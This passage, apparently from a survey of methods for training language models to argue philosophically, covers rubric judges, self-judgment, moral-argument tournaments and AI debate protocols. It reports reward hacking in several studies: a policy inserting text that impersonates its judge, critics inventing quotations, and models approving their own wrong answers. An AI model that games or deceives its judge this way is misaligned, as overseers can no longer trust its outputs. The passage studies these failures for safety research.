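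Judging criteria separately also has limits. Two human experts agreed well on whether an answer met each of Chiu and colleagues' criteria, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best judge model, GPT-5, reached about 77 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. But an argument depends on how its parts fit together. Each sentence in the fluent essay on Newcomb's problem might look acceptable alone, but the essay's main fault is that two of them conflict. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubric scoring doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. A criterion such as "the conclusion follows from the premises" would address this, but the judge would then have to evaluate the whole essay, the difficult task the rubric was supposed to break up.

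The weakest premise is that the judge stays reliable during training. Mahmoud and colleagues detected exploitation by consulting stronger judges, which isn't possible when the policy is itself among the strongest models. They also propose a test that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards.

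Under weak judges, the gap stopped closing at about the time the stronger judges' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. Under the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even in the medical run where the leading models preferred the original answers when judging without the rubric. The test can therefore detect a judge's errors but not omissions from the rubric.

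Comparing answers without the rubric does reveal this, and philosophers could make the comparison. They would read pairs of essays, one written before training and one after, without knowing which was which or seeing the criteria. About thirty pairs would be enough to detect a preference as strong as the 78.4 per cent in the medical run, so a developer could repeat the comparison several times during training.

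## Letting a model judge and repair its own arguments

Rubric training needs someone to write good criteria and, ideally, a judge more capable than the policy, but a model can also be trained on its own judgments without either. It writes arguments, criticises them and scores them, and the scores become the reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early version of this method. The hope was that as the model improved, it would also become a better judge, which would further improve its training, although the gains would probably level off.

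This process has no outside standard. If a model mistakes a fluent evasion for a reply to an objection, it will write evasions and then reward them. A frozen judge's parameters stay fixed while the policy's change. The judge can be another model or a copy of the policy saved before training; Goel and colleagues used such a copy to score research plans. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback: once the policy satisfies every distinction a frozen judge can make, it learns nothing from further training. A judge that learns alongside the policy could allow further improvement, but if it learns from its own verdicts, it may reinforce its own biases.

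### Self-judgment on checkable problems

Self-judgment works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds and Lopez, 2025) used it to improve small models on number puzzles and competition integrals without giving them any solutions. Integrals suit the method because anyone can check an answer by differentiating it.

The same pattern appears when models revise their answers without any training. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers with no outside feedback. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1 per cent of cases. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it made correct answers wrong in up to 13.25 per cent of cases. In a word game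 with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue about 99 per cent of the time and scored worse.

Self-judgment can fail badly even in mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school problems while preventing it from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy at about 20 per cent. The model judged its own answers without an answer key. During training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed flat. Other models accepted many of the same errors. A panel of three models from different developers passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve an answer for it to pass.

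Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's. In a smaller test, this cut the share of wrong answers it approved from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. The remedy depends on the question having one right answer. If a judge first decided in favour of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and then approved only essays that reached the same conclusion, it would just be rewarding agreement with itself.

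### A tournament of moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, October 2026) directly tests self-judgment on moral questions. It starts from the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better.

They first had a larger model extract 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model also translated each dilemma into logical statements: a premise P describing the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver then kept the dilemma only if

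- P and D₁ could both be true;
- P and D₂ could both be true;
- P, D₁ and D₂ could not all be true.

Suppose a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. He can't both feed the child and obey the law, so an essay can't escape the conflict by proposing a compromise. The solver passed 156 dilemmas, but it checked only their logical translations. These treat both duties as absolute, so they can't express that one outweighs the other, which is usually what people disagree about.

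The researchers paired every dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, the policy, a small open model called Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight answers arguing from the assigned framework. The same model, with the same parameters, then compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 56 comparisons per prompt. Its instructions listed 15 qualities of a good argument, covering logic, rhetoric and "dialectic", which includes answering likely objections. Only the overall verdict affected the reward, and if the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie.

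A statistical model converted the results into a strength s for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. The reward was

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.3 zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the group's average. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven. It adjusted only the visible answer and not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

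The method depends on whether the model can recognise a good argument, so the researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that crowdworkers had rated. On about two-thirds of the pairs, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, and on those it chose the argument people preferred 78.5 per cent of the time. It agreed with people 93.3 per cent of the time where their preference was strongest and 55 per cent where they were nearly indifferent. This is respectable for a small model. But people wrote those arguments, and nobody rated the essays that the policy wrote during training, where a judge is most likely to go wrong.

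Training did not make the model a better judge. It agreed with people as often as before on the pairs it could decide, but the share of pairs it could not decide rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the policy's moral judgment on three existing benchmarks. The first comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) and includes 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers presented each scenario's two options in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed.

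The second, ELEPHANT, measures forms of flattery that *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied in requests for personal advice. One form is accepting the user's framing, as when someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the model offers tips without suggesting that the fear is sensible. Another is moral sycophancy, or siding with whoever tells the story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. The test also presents the mother's version, and a model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself.

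The third benchmark, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can pick the moral of a fable from five candidates. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells the crane that keeping its head is reward enough. The correct moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked.

The table compares the policy before and after training, and also shows the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

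| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with both parties to a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

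The first row shows that training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on which option came first. Such verdicts are bad whatever the right answer is. Good moral judgment requires being unaffected by order, but it also requires much more. A model that always chose the more cautious option would never change its verdict, and it could still be wrong every time. A developer who tracked only the first row would have missed that the policy was no better at resisting a one-sided story and was slightly worse at interpreting fables. Any method that rewards consistency directly carries the same risk.

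The figures for indirect advice and framing are less reliable than the others because the model being tested scored its own answers on both. A frozen 31-billion-parameter judge confirmed the direction of each change due to training but not the levels. By its scoring, indirect advice fell from 11.2 per cent of answers before training to 0.6 per cent after, and acceptance of the user's framing rose from 54.3 to 58.6 per cent.

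The policy's style changed more than its judgment. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and the reward favoured these words more than any other feature the researchers measured. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while words such as "thus" became more common. The answers therefore gave fewer explicit reasons and concessions, and more conclusions about what someone is obliged to do. This happened under all five frameworks, and the essays written for Kantian prompts used less Kantian vocabulary than before.

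The answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer with the other seven, so it had no effect when all eight grew together. A fixed word limit would have prevented this.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model's decisiveness is connected to its acceptance of the user's framing. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to find are in the user's question. The results with four examples fit this explanation, since the examples made the model more decisive than training did and much more likely to accept the user's framing. The researchers did not test whether the two tendencies increase together during training.

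Four random examples were enough to reduce the share of changed verdicts to 4.3 per cent, though they raised acceptance of the user's framing to 81.4 per cent. The untrained model could evidently already give stable verdicts, so the tournament probably changed its disposition more than its capability. The chosen examples reduced moral sycophancy, which the training had not done, but they also led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without them.

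Two variants of the training, one using invented dilemmas and the other also adjusting the model's reasoning, produced similarly steady verdicts and somewhat more sycophancy. So the pattern probably doesn't come from the novels or from leaving the reasoning alone. But the experiment covered one small model, each version ran only once, and training lasted only two passes through the data. No version used a frozen judge, so the problem may be rewarding arguments for how good they seem, rather than having the model judge itself.

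### The Counterexample Game

The tournament selected among arguments but did not repair them. Repair is central to philosophy. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks whether one should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. A philosopher who accepts the counterexample has to revise the definition.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (May 2026) tested whether language models improve definitions in this way, without training the models. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model proposed a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeated. The revising copy was told not to merely list exceptions.

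The experiment had two versions. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds, which is closer to pure self-correction. Opus 4.5 also rated the results of both versions.

In the longer version, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy rating rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 considered valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Some fall is natural, because a better definition has fewer counterexamples, but the definitions had stopped improving. The prompt also asked for a new counterexample every round, whether or not a good one remained. Each bad counterexample could still prompt a repair, and the definitions turned into lists of special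 cases. Letting the critic report that it had found nothing might help, although a critic that stopped too early would leave real faults in place.

Showing the models all the earlier rounds made little difference. In the Opus 4.5 games, some conditions kept disappearing and returning. For instance, the requirement that an expert understand principles came and went about four times in each 10-round game.

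The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus 4.5 games without knowing which round each came from. They accepted 32 per cent on average, whereas Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. All five accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the claim that a game is an activity done for fun. Opus 4.5 accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, but four of the five people disagreed. Opus 4.5 defended its verdict partly by appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists, which is a weak argument when the question is whether the definition fits the concept.

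People disagreed with Opus 4.5 mostly when it accepted a counterexample. Of the 300 individual human ratings, 180 were of counterexamples it had accepted, and 96 of those ratings (53 per cent) were rejections. The other 120 were of counterexamples it had rejected, and only 12 (10 per cent) were acceptances. Its approval therefore did not reliably predict human approval, while its rejections were fairly reliable. If a developer used its approval as a reward, the critic would learn to produce counterexamples that Opus 4.5 wrongly finds convincing.

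The human raters were not a very firm standard either, since pairs of them agreed 57 to 78 per cent of the time, with a kappa between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus 4.5 agreed with the majority verdict about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.42. There were only five raters, two of whom designed the experiment, so we can't tell from their verdicts how philosophers in general would judge these cases. Drucker and Mahowald also did not ask people to play the game, so we don't know whether human definitions would have improved over the same number of rounds.

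### Improvement without outside correction

The two studies tested different things, but both changed form a lot and substance little. The tournament made verdicts firmer and essays longer, and the Counterexample Game made definitions longer. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found something similar when GPT-3.5 repeatedly edited college application essays and scored them itself. Its scores rose while human ratings stalled and then fell. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, so results from small models and 2025 models may be too pessimistic about current ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation, perhaps because they no longer shared misreadings of the instructions.

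If a model judged a tournament of its own essays on Newcomb's problem, it would reward the ones it already found most convincing. If it slightly favoured the dominance argument, training would probably make its essays more emphatic that a rational agent must take both boxes, and its verdict would be the same whichever option came first. Neither the emphasis nor the consistency would be evidence for two-boxing. When repairing its own arguments, the model might start with the rule "choose the act with the highest expected payoff", accept Newcomb's problem as a counterexample and add an exception for predictors who have already acted. The new rule would give the causal theorist's answer, but it would not explain why these predictors need an exception.

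Some methods still let a model judge itself but give the judge information that the policy lacks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model to write a rubric from a document that the policy had to search for. This raised average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks by up to 10.4 points. A question about free will has no such document to base a rubric on, though the model's creative writing scores also rose.

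Chu and colleagues instead trained the judge on pairs of answers in which they assumed beforehand which was better. For example, they ranked an answer assembled from separately solved parts above one that the same model wrote in a single attempt. Their policy scored 8.0 points higher on open-ended tasks than policies trained by rival methods, and it kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others declined after two. The assumption is riskier in philosophy, where an essay assembled from parts may address more points but contradict itself.

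*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping at least one acceptance test outside the control of an agent that rewrites its own rules and tests. Philosophers could provide such a test for a model's counterexamples without reading all of them. If the pattern in Drucker and Mahowald's ratings holds, a developer could discard the 40 per cent that the model rejects, losing few good ones, and ask philosophers to judge the rest.

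## Debate as a training signal

A model that judges its own arguments tends to miss the same errors it missed when writing them. Debate instead has two models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each gets more reward by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge must be able to recognise a mistake when a debater points to it, but doesn't have to find it unaided.

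### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The model is trained through self-play, improving by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer and skip the debate.

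Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up defending Alaska. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters considered decisive, not a full comparison of the destinations.

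The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Otherwise, debate trains models to mislead the judge, just as training on approval can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by subject.

### One path through a large tree

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how little a judge may need to check. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Bob chooses the half he disputes, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number.

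| Round | Alice's claims | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 primes in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 2 primes in 9–12, 1 prime in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 1 prime in 9–10, 1 prime in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 4 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

In each round, the judge checks that Alice's two figures add up to the total she is defending. At the end, the judge checks whether 9 is prime. It isn't, because 9 = 3 × 3. If a total is wrong and two figures add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, so Alice can't avoid giving a wrong figure, however she divides the range. If she had said six, she could have given the right figure every time, and Bob would have had no wrong figure to challenge.

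The ranges form a tree with 16 numbers at the bottom, and the debaters followed one path down it. For a billion numbers, the path would have only 30 steps. Many arguments have a similar structure, in which a conclusion depends on several premises and each premise depends on further reasons. A debater who must defend whichever step the opponent disputes cannot hide a false premise among true ones if the opponent can find it.

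Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. In a debate about a question q, Alice is right if

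∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can open with a statement x₀ and then respond to whatever Bob says, at every turn, so that the judge accepts her answer in the end. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

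The theorem assumes that the judge follows H without error, that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and that they play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach this limit. In their only experiment, two agents revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

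### Obfuscated arguments

Limited computing power is a serious problem for real debaters. In the counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false claim, but a dishonest debater can divide the range in a way that makes this impossible to work out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), citing 2020 work by Barnes in which it arose without anyone planning it.

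Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody has published a practical way of finding them. Alice argues that the number has no factor from 2 up to some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Each time Bob guesses correctly, Alice divides the disputed range again, so he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to find the factor.

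Bob could present the quick test as his own argument. Alice could then reply that the test's proof must contain an error she can't locate, which is what Bob says about her argument. The judge cannot solve this with a simple rule. If the judge always sides with the debater who alleges a hidden error, every long, correct argument loses. If the judge always sides against that debater, anyone can defend a false claim by making the argument complicated enough.

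One solution is to require the whole argument in writing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe such a protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). A debater writes out every step, the opponent points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice couldn't do this for the 600-digit number, because listing every possible factor would take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer, so someone training a model to draft contracts would need to read only a few sentences of each one.

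This protocol works only if the debaters can write out the full argument in steps that careful people could judge. A model defending a large program, for example, would have to document how and why every part works. That removes much of debate's original appeal, which was that nobody would have to write out the whole tree of arguments.

The newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the tree but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to say which is false. Alice then chooses one and argues that Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the factoring example, he can give each half of the range a 50 per cent chance of containing no factor. Alice can't show that either figure is wrong, because she doesn't know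 where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy after fixing the prover's, and it doesn't show that training would find that strategy. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

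If an argument needs all of its 100 independent steps to be true, its conclusion has a 90 per cent chance when each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, but only a 37 per cent chance when each step has a 99 per cent chance. Nobody can estimate the probability of a philosophical premise that precisely, so the argument is unstable. A conclusion that follows from any one of three independent arguments is more stable. If each argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9 per cent, and lowering each to 80 per cent reduces this only to 99.2 per cent.

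Prover-estimator debate rejects true conclusions that only unstable arguments can support, because the protocol can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. This may be a serious limitation in philosophy, where long deductive arguments often depend on every step. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The current version, from July 2026, corrects the error.

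### Training with a weaker judge

These theorems describe ideal debaters, so researchers also need to test debate training on real models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports the strongest test so far, run at Google DeepMind. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is another name for training with a judge model.

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of them by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Training worked as follows:

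1. The policy wrote a solution, with private reasoning that neither the critic nor the judge could see.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acted as a critic and wrote a short response to the solution.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

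For comparison, the researchers trained one version of the policy with the judge but no critic, and another with the correct answers as the reward. In the two versions with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
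| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers. Peak accuracy differs by only about two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak is more useful than one that reaches it briefly.

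The judge stayed accurate for longer when there was a critic. Without one, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell steadily as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The policy began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers by 30 per cent of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

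The critics also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early experiments with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. They think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it. But the limits also stop a critic from explaining subtle errors in enough detail, which would be a bigger problem in philosophy than in school mathematics.

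The reward also led the critic to disregard its instructions. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. Instead, it learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to complain about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. Prompting it to present the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

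The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver write a rebuttal brought the accuracy of the final answers nearly back to the level reached with the ordinary judge, although the rebuttals also relied on bold text and accusations.

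In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on the correct answers. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Being able to identify a wrong solution is evidently not enough if the judge resists changing its verdict or judges inconsistently.

The evidence comes from only a few training runs. Kenton and colleagues ran debate four times, the version without a critic three times and training on correct answers once. They calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, and devoted only about half of each batch to the solver.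 Slower training may itself delay reward hacking, so the critic may not be the only reason the judge stayed accurate.

### Why other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Accuracy can still rise under these conditions because reinforcement learning compares answers with one another. If the critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, but correct ones are accepted slightly more often, training still favours correct solutions.

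The results probably differ partly because the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier collection. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so the easiest way for it to win is to learn to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues' strict word limits may also have made misleading the judge harder.

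*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before any training. It compares debate with a version in which the solver defends its answer unopposed, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

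| Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

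The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. With only five pairs, they cannot fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

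In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Their critics could agree with the solver and had never been trained to win. A rebuttal did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, and judges need rebuttals more when the critic has learned to bluff.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the effect of training without changing the models. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated how accurate the solver would be if each side chose, from several attempts, the one most likely to persuade the judge.

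On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the critic's best attempt instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. These results suggest that a developer might as well save money by leaving the critic untrained.

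Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, training a solver against a frozen critic worked no better than training it with the judge alone. The most plausible explanation is that the two studies put different amounts of pressure on the solver. Picking the best of ten attempts can only find arguments the model already tends to write, while a long training run can teach it new ways to get past a frozen critic. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

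### Debates about a hidden text

Earlier experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models that had read a story argued about its contents before judges who had not. Both human and model judges answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to win such debates and found that the judge's accuracy improved.

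In these experiments, a debater can win by quoting the passage that settles the question, but no passage settles an argument about free will. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence.

The use of a hidden text also complicates the claim that persuasion can be a better training goal than truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by evolving prompts, without changing the models. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, discarded half of the prompts in each family and had a model write variations on the survivors. In one version, a prompt scored by winning debates, and in the other,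 pairs of prompts scored by helping the judge choose the right answer.

The gap between accuracy on training questions and accuracy on new questions was up to 13.94 per cent smaller for the prompts selected for persuasion, which did at least as well on the new questions. Reedi and colleagues argue that persuasion forces a debater to produce reasons, while a model that only has to be right can memorise. However, they trained on at most 100 questions and sometimes on as few as three, which makes memorising unusually easy. In one run, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts from the deception family overtook them in the last two. This is a reason to doubt that stronger pressure to persuade would keep producing honest arguments.

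### Debate with an answer key

Researchers also use "debate" for a method with no judge to persuade. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained small models to do this on mathematics problems. A critic's score depended on how much more accurate it was than the average of the first answers, so it gained most by solving a problem that the others had got wrong. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 39.9 to 41.9 per cent. The researchers distinguish their method from the adversarial debate that Irving and colleagues proposed.

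*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by showing it two of its own solutions to a problem, often with different answers, and rewarding it for settling on the correct one. The model then performed better both alone and in groups. The method needs an answer key during training, so it could help with conceptual questions only if the skill of weighing conflicting solutions transferred to subjects where nobody can supply one.

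### From checkable answers to arguments

Nearly all the evidence on debate as a training signal comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to check whether training worked. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the question is subjective. Unlike a judge of philosophy, their judge could also try to solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the solver's, and it had to decide only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was good.

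In an essay on Newcomb's problem, debate would work best on the calculations, because the judge could repeat any that a critic disputed. Training would then favour essays with correct calculations and no contradictions that a critic could quote. But if the critic disputes the premise that a choice should be judged by what it causes, the debaters can divide that premise into smaller claims and may still never reach one that the judge can check as easily as a calculation.

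## Debate on questions with no agreed answer

Researchers cannot check a debate judge's verdict on a conceptual question against a known answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay about testing debate on people, notes that developers would train directly on a source of truth if they had one, but without one they cannot measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. A developer therefore has to decide what a win is evidence of before rewarding a model for winning debates about free will.

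### What a verdict can mean

Suppose a judge hears a debate on Newcomb's problem and decides in favour of taking both boxes. On the most ambitious reading, the verdict is evidence that taking both boxes is rational. That reading is correct only if true claims have an advantage in debate, and the size of that advantage probably depends on the subject. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the most convincing solution to a system of equations is also the most accurate, but in a debate about which of two immigration policies does more good, a lie may be more convincing than the correct answer.

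A more modest reading is that the verdict is a prediction of what this judge would conclude after hearing everything. A debate follows only one line of argument, but each debater picks the line most likely to win. If the two-boxer wins on that line, the others would probably have ended the same way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly defines the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and a warning about their own biases. Under this definition, two judges could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken, and according to the essay, some disagreements would probably survive even ideal reflection.

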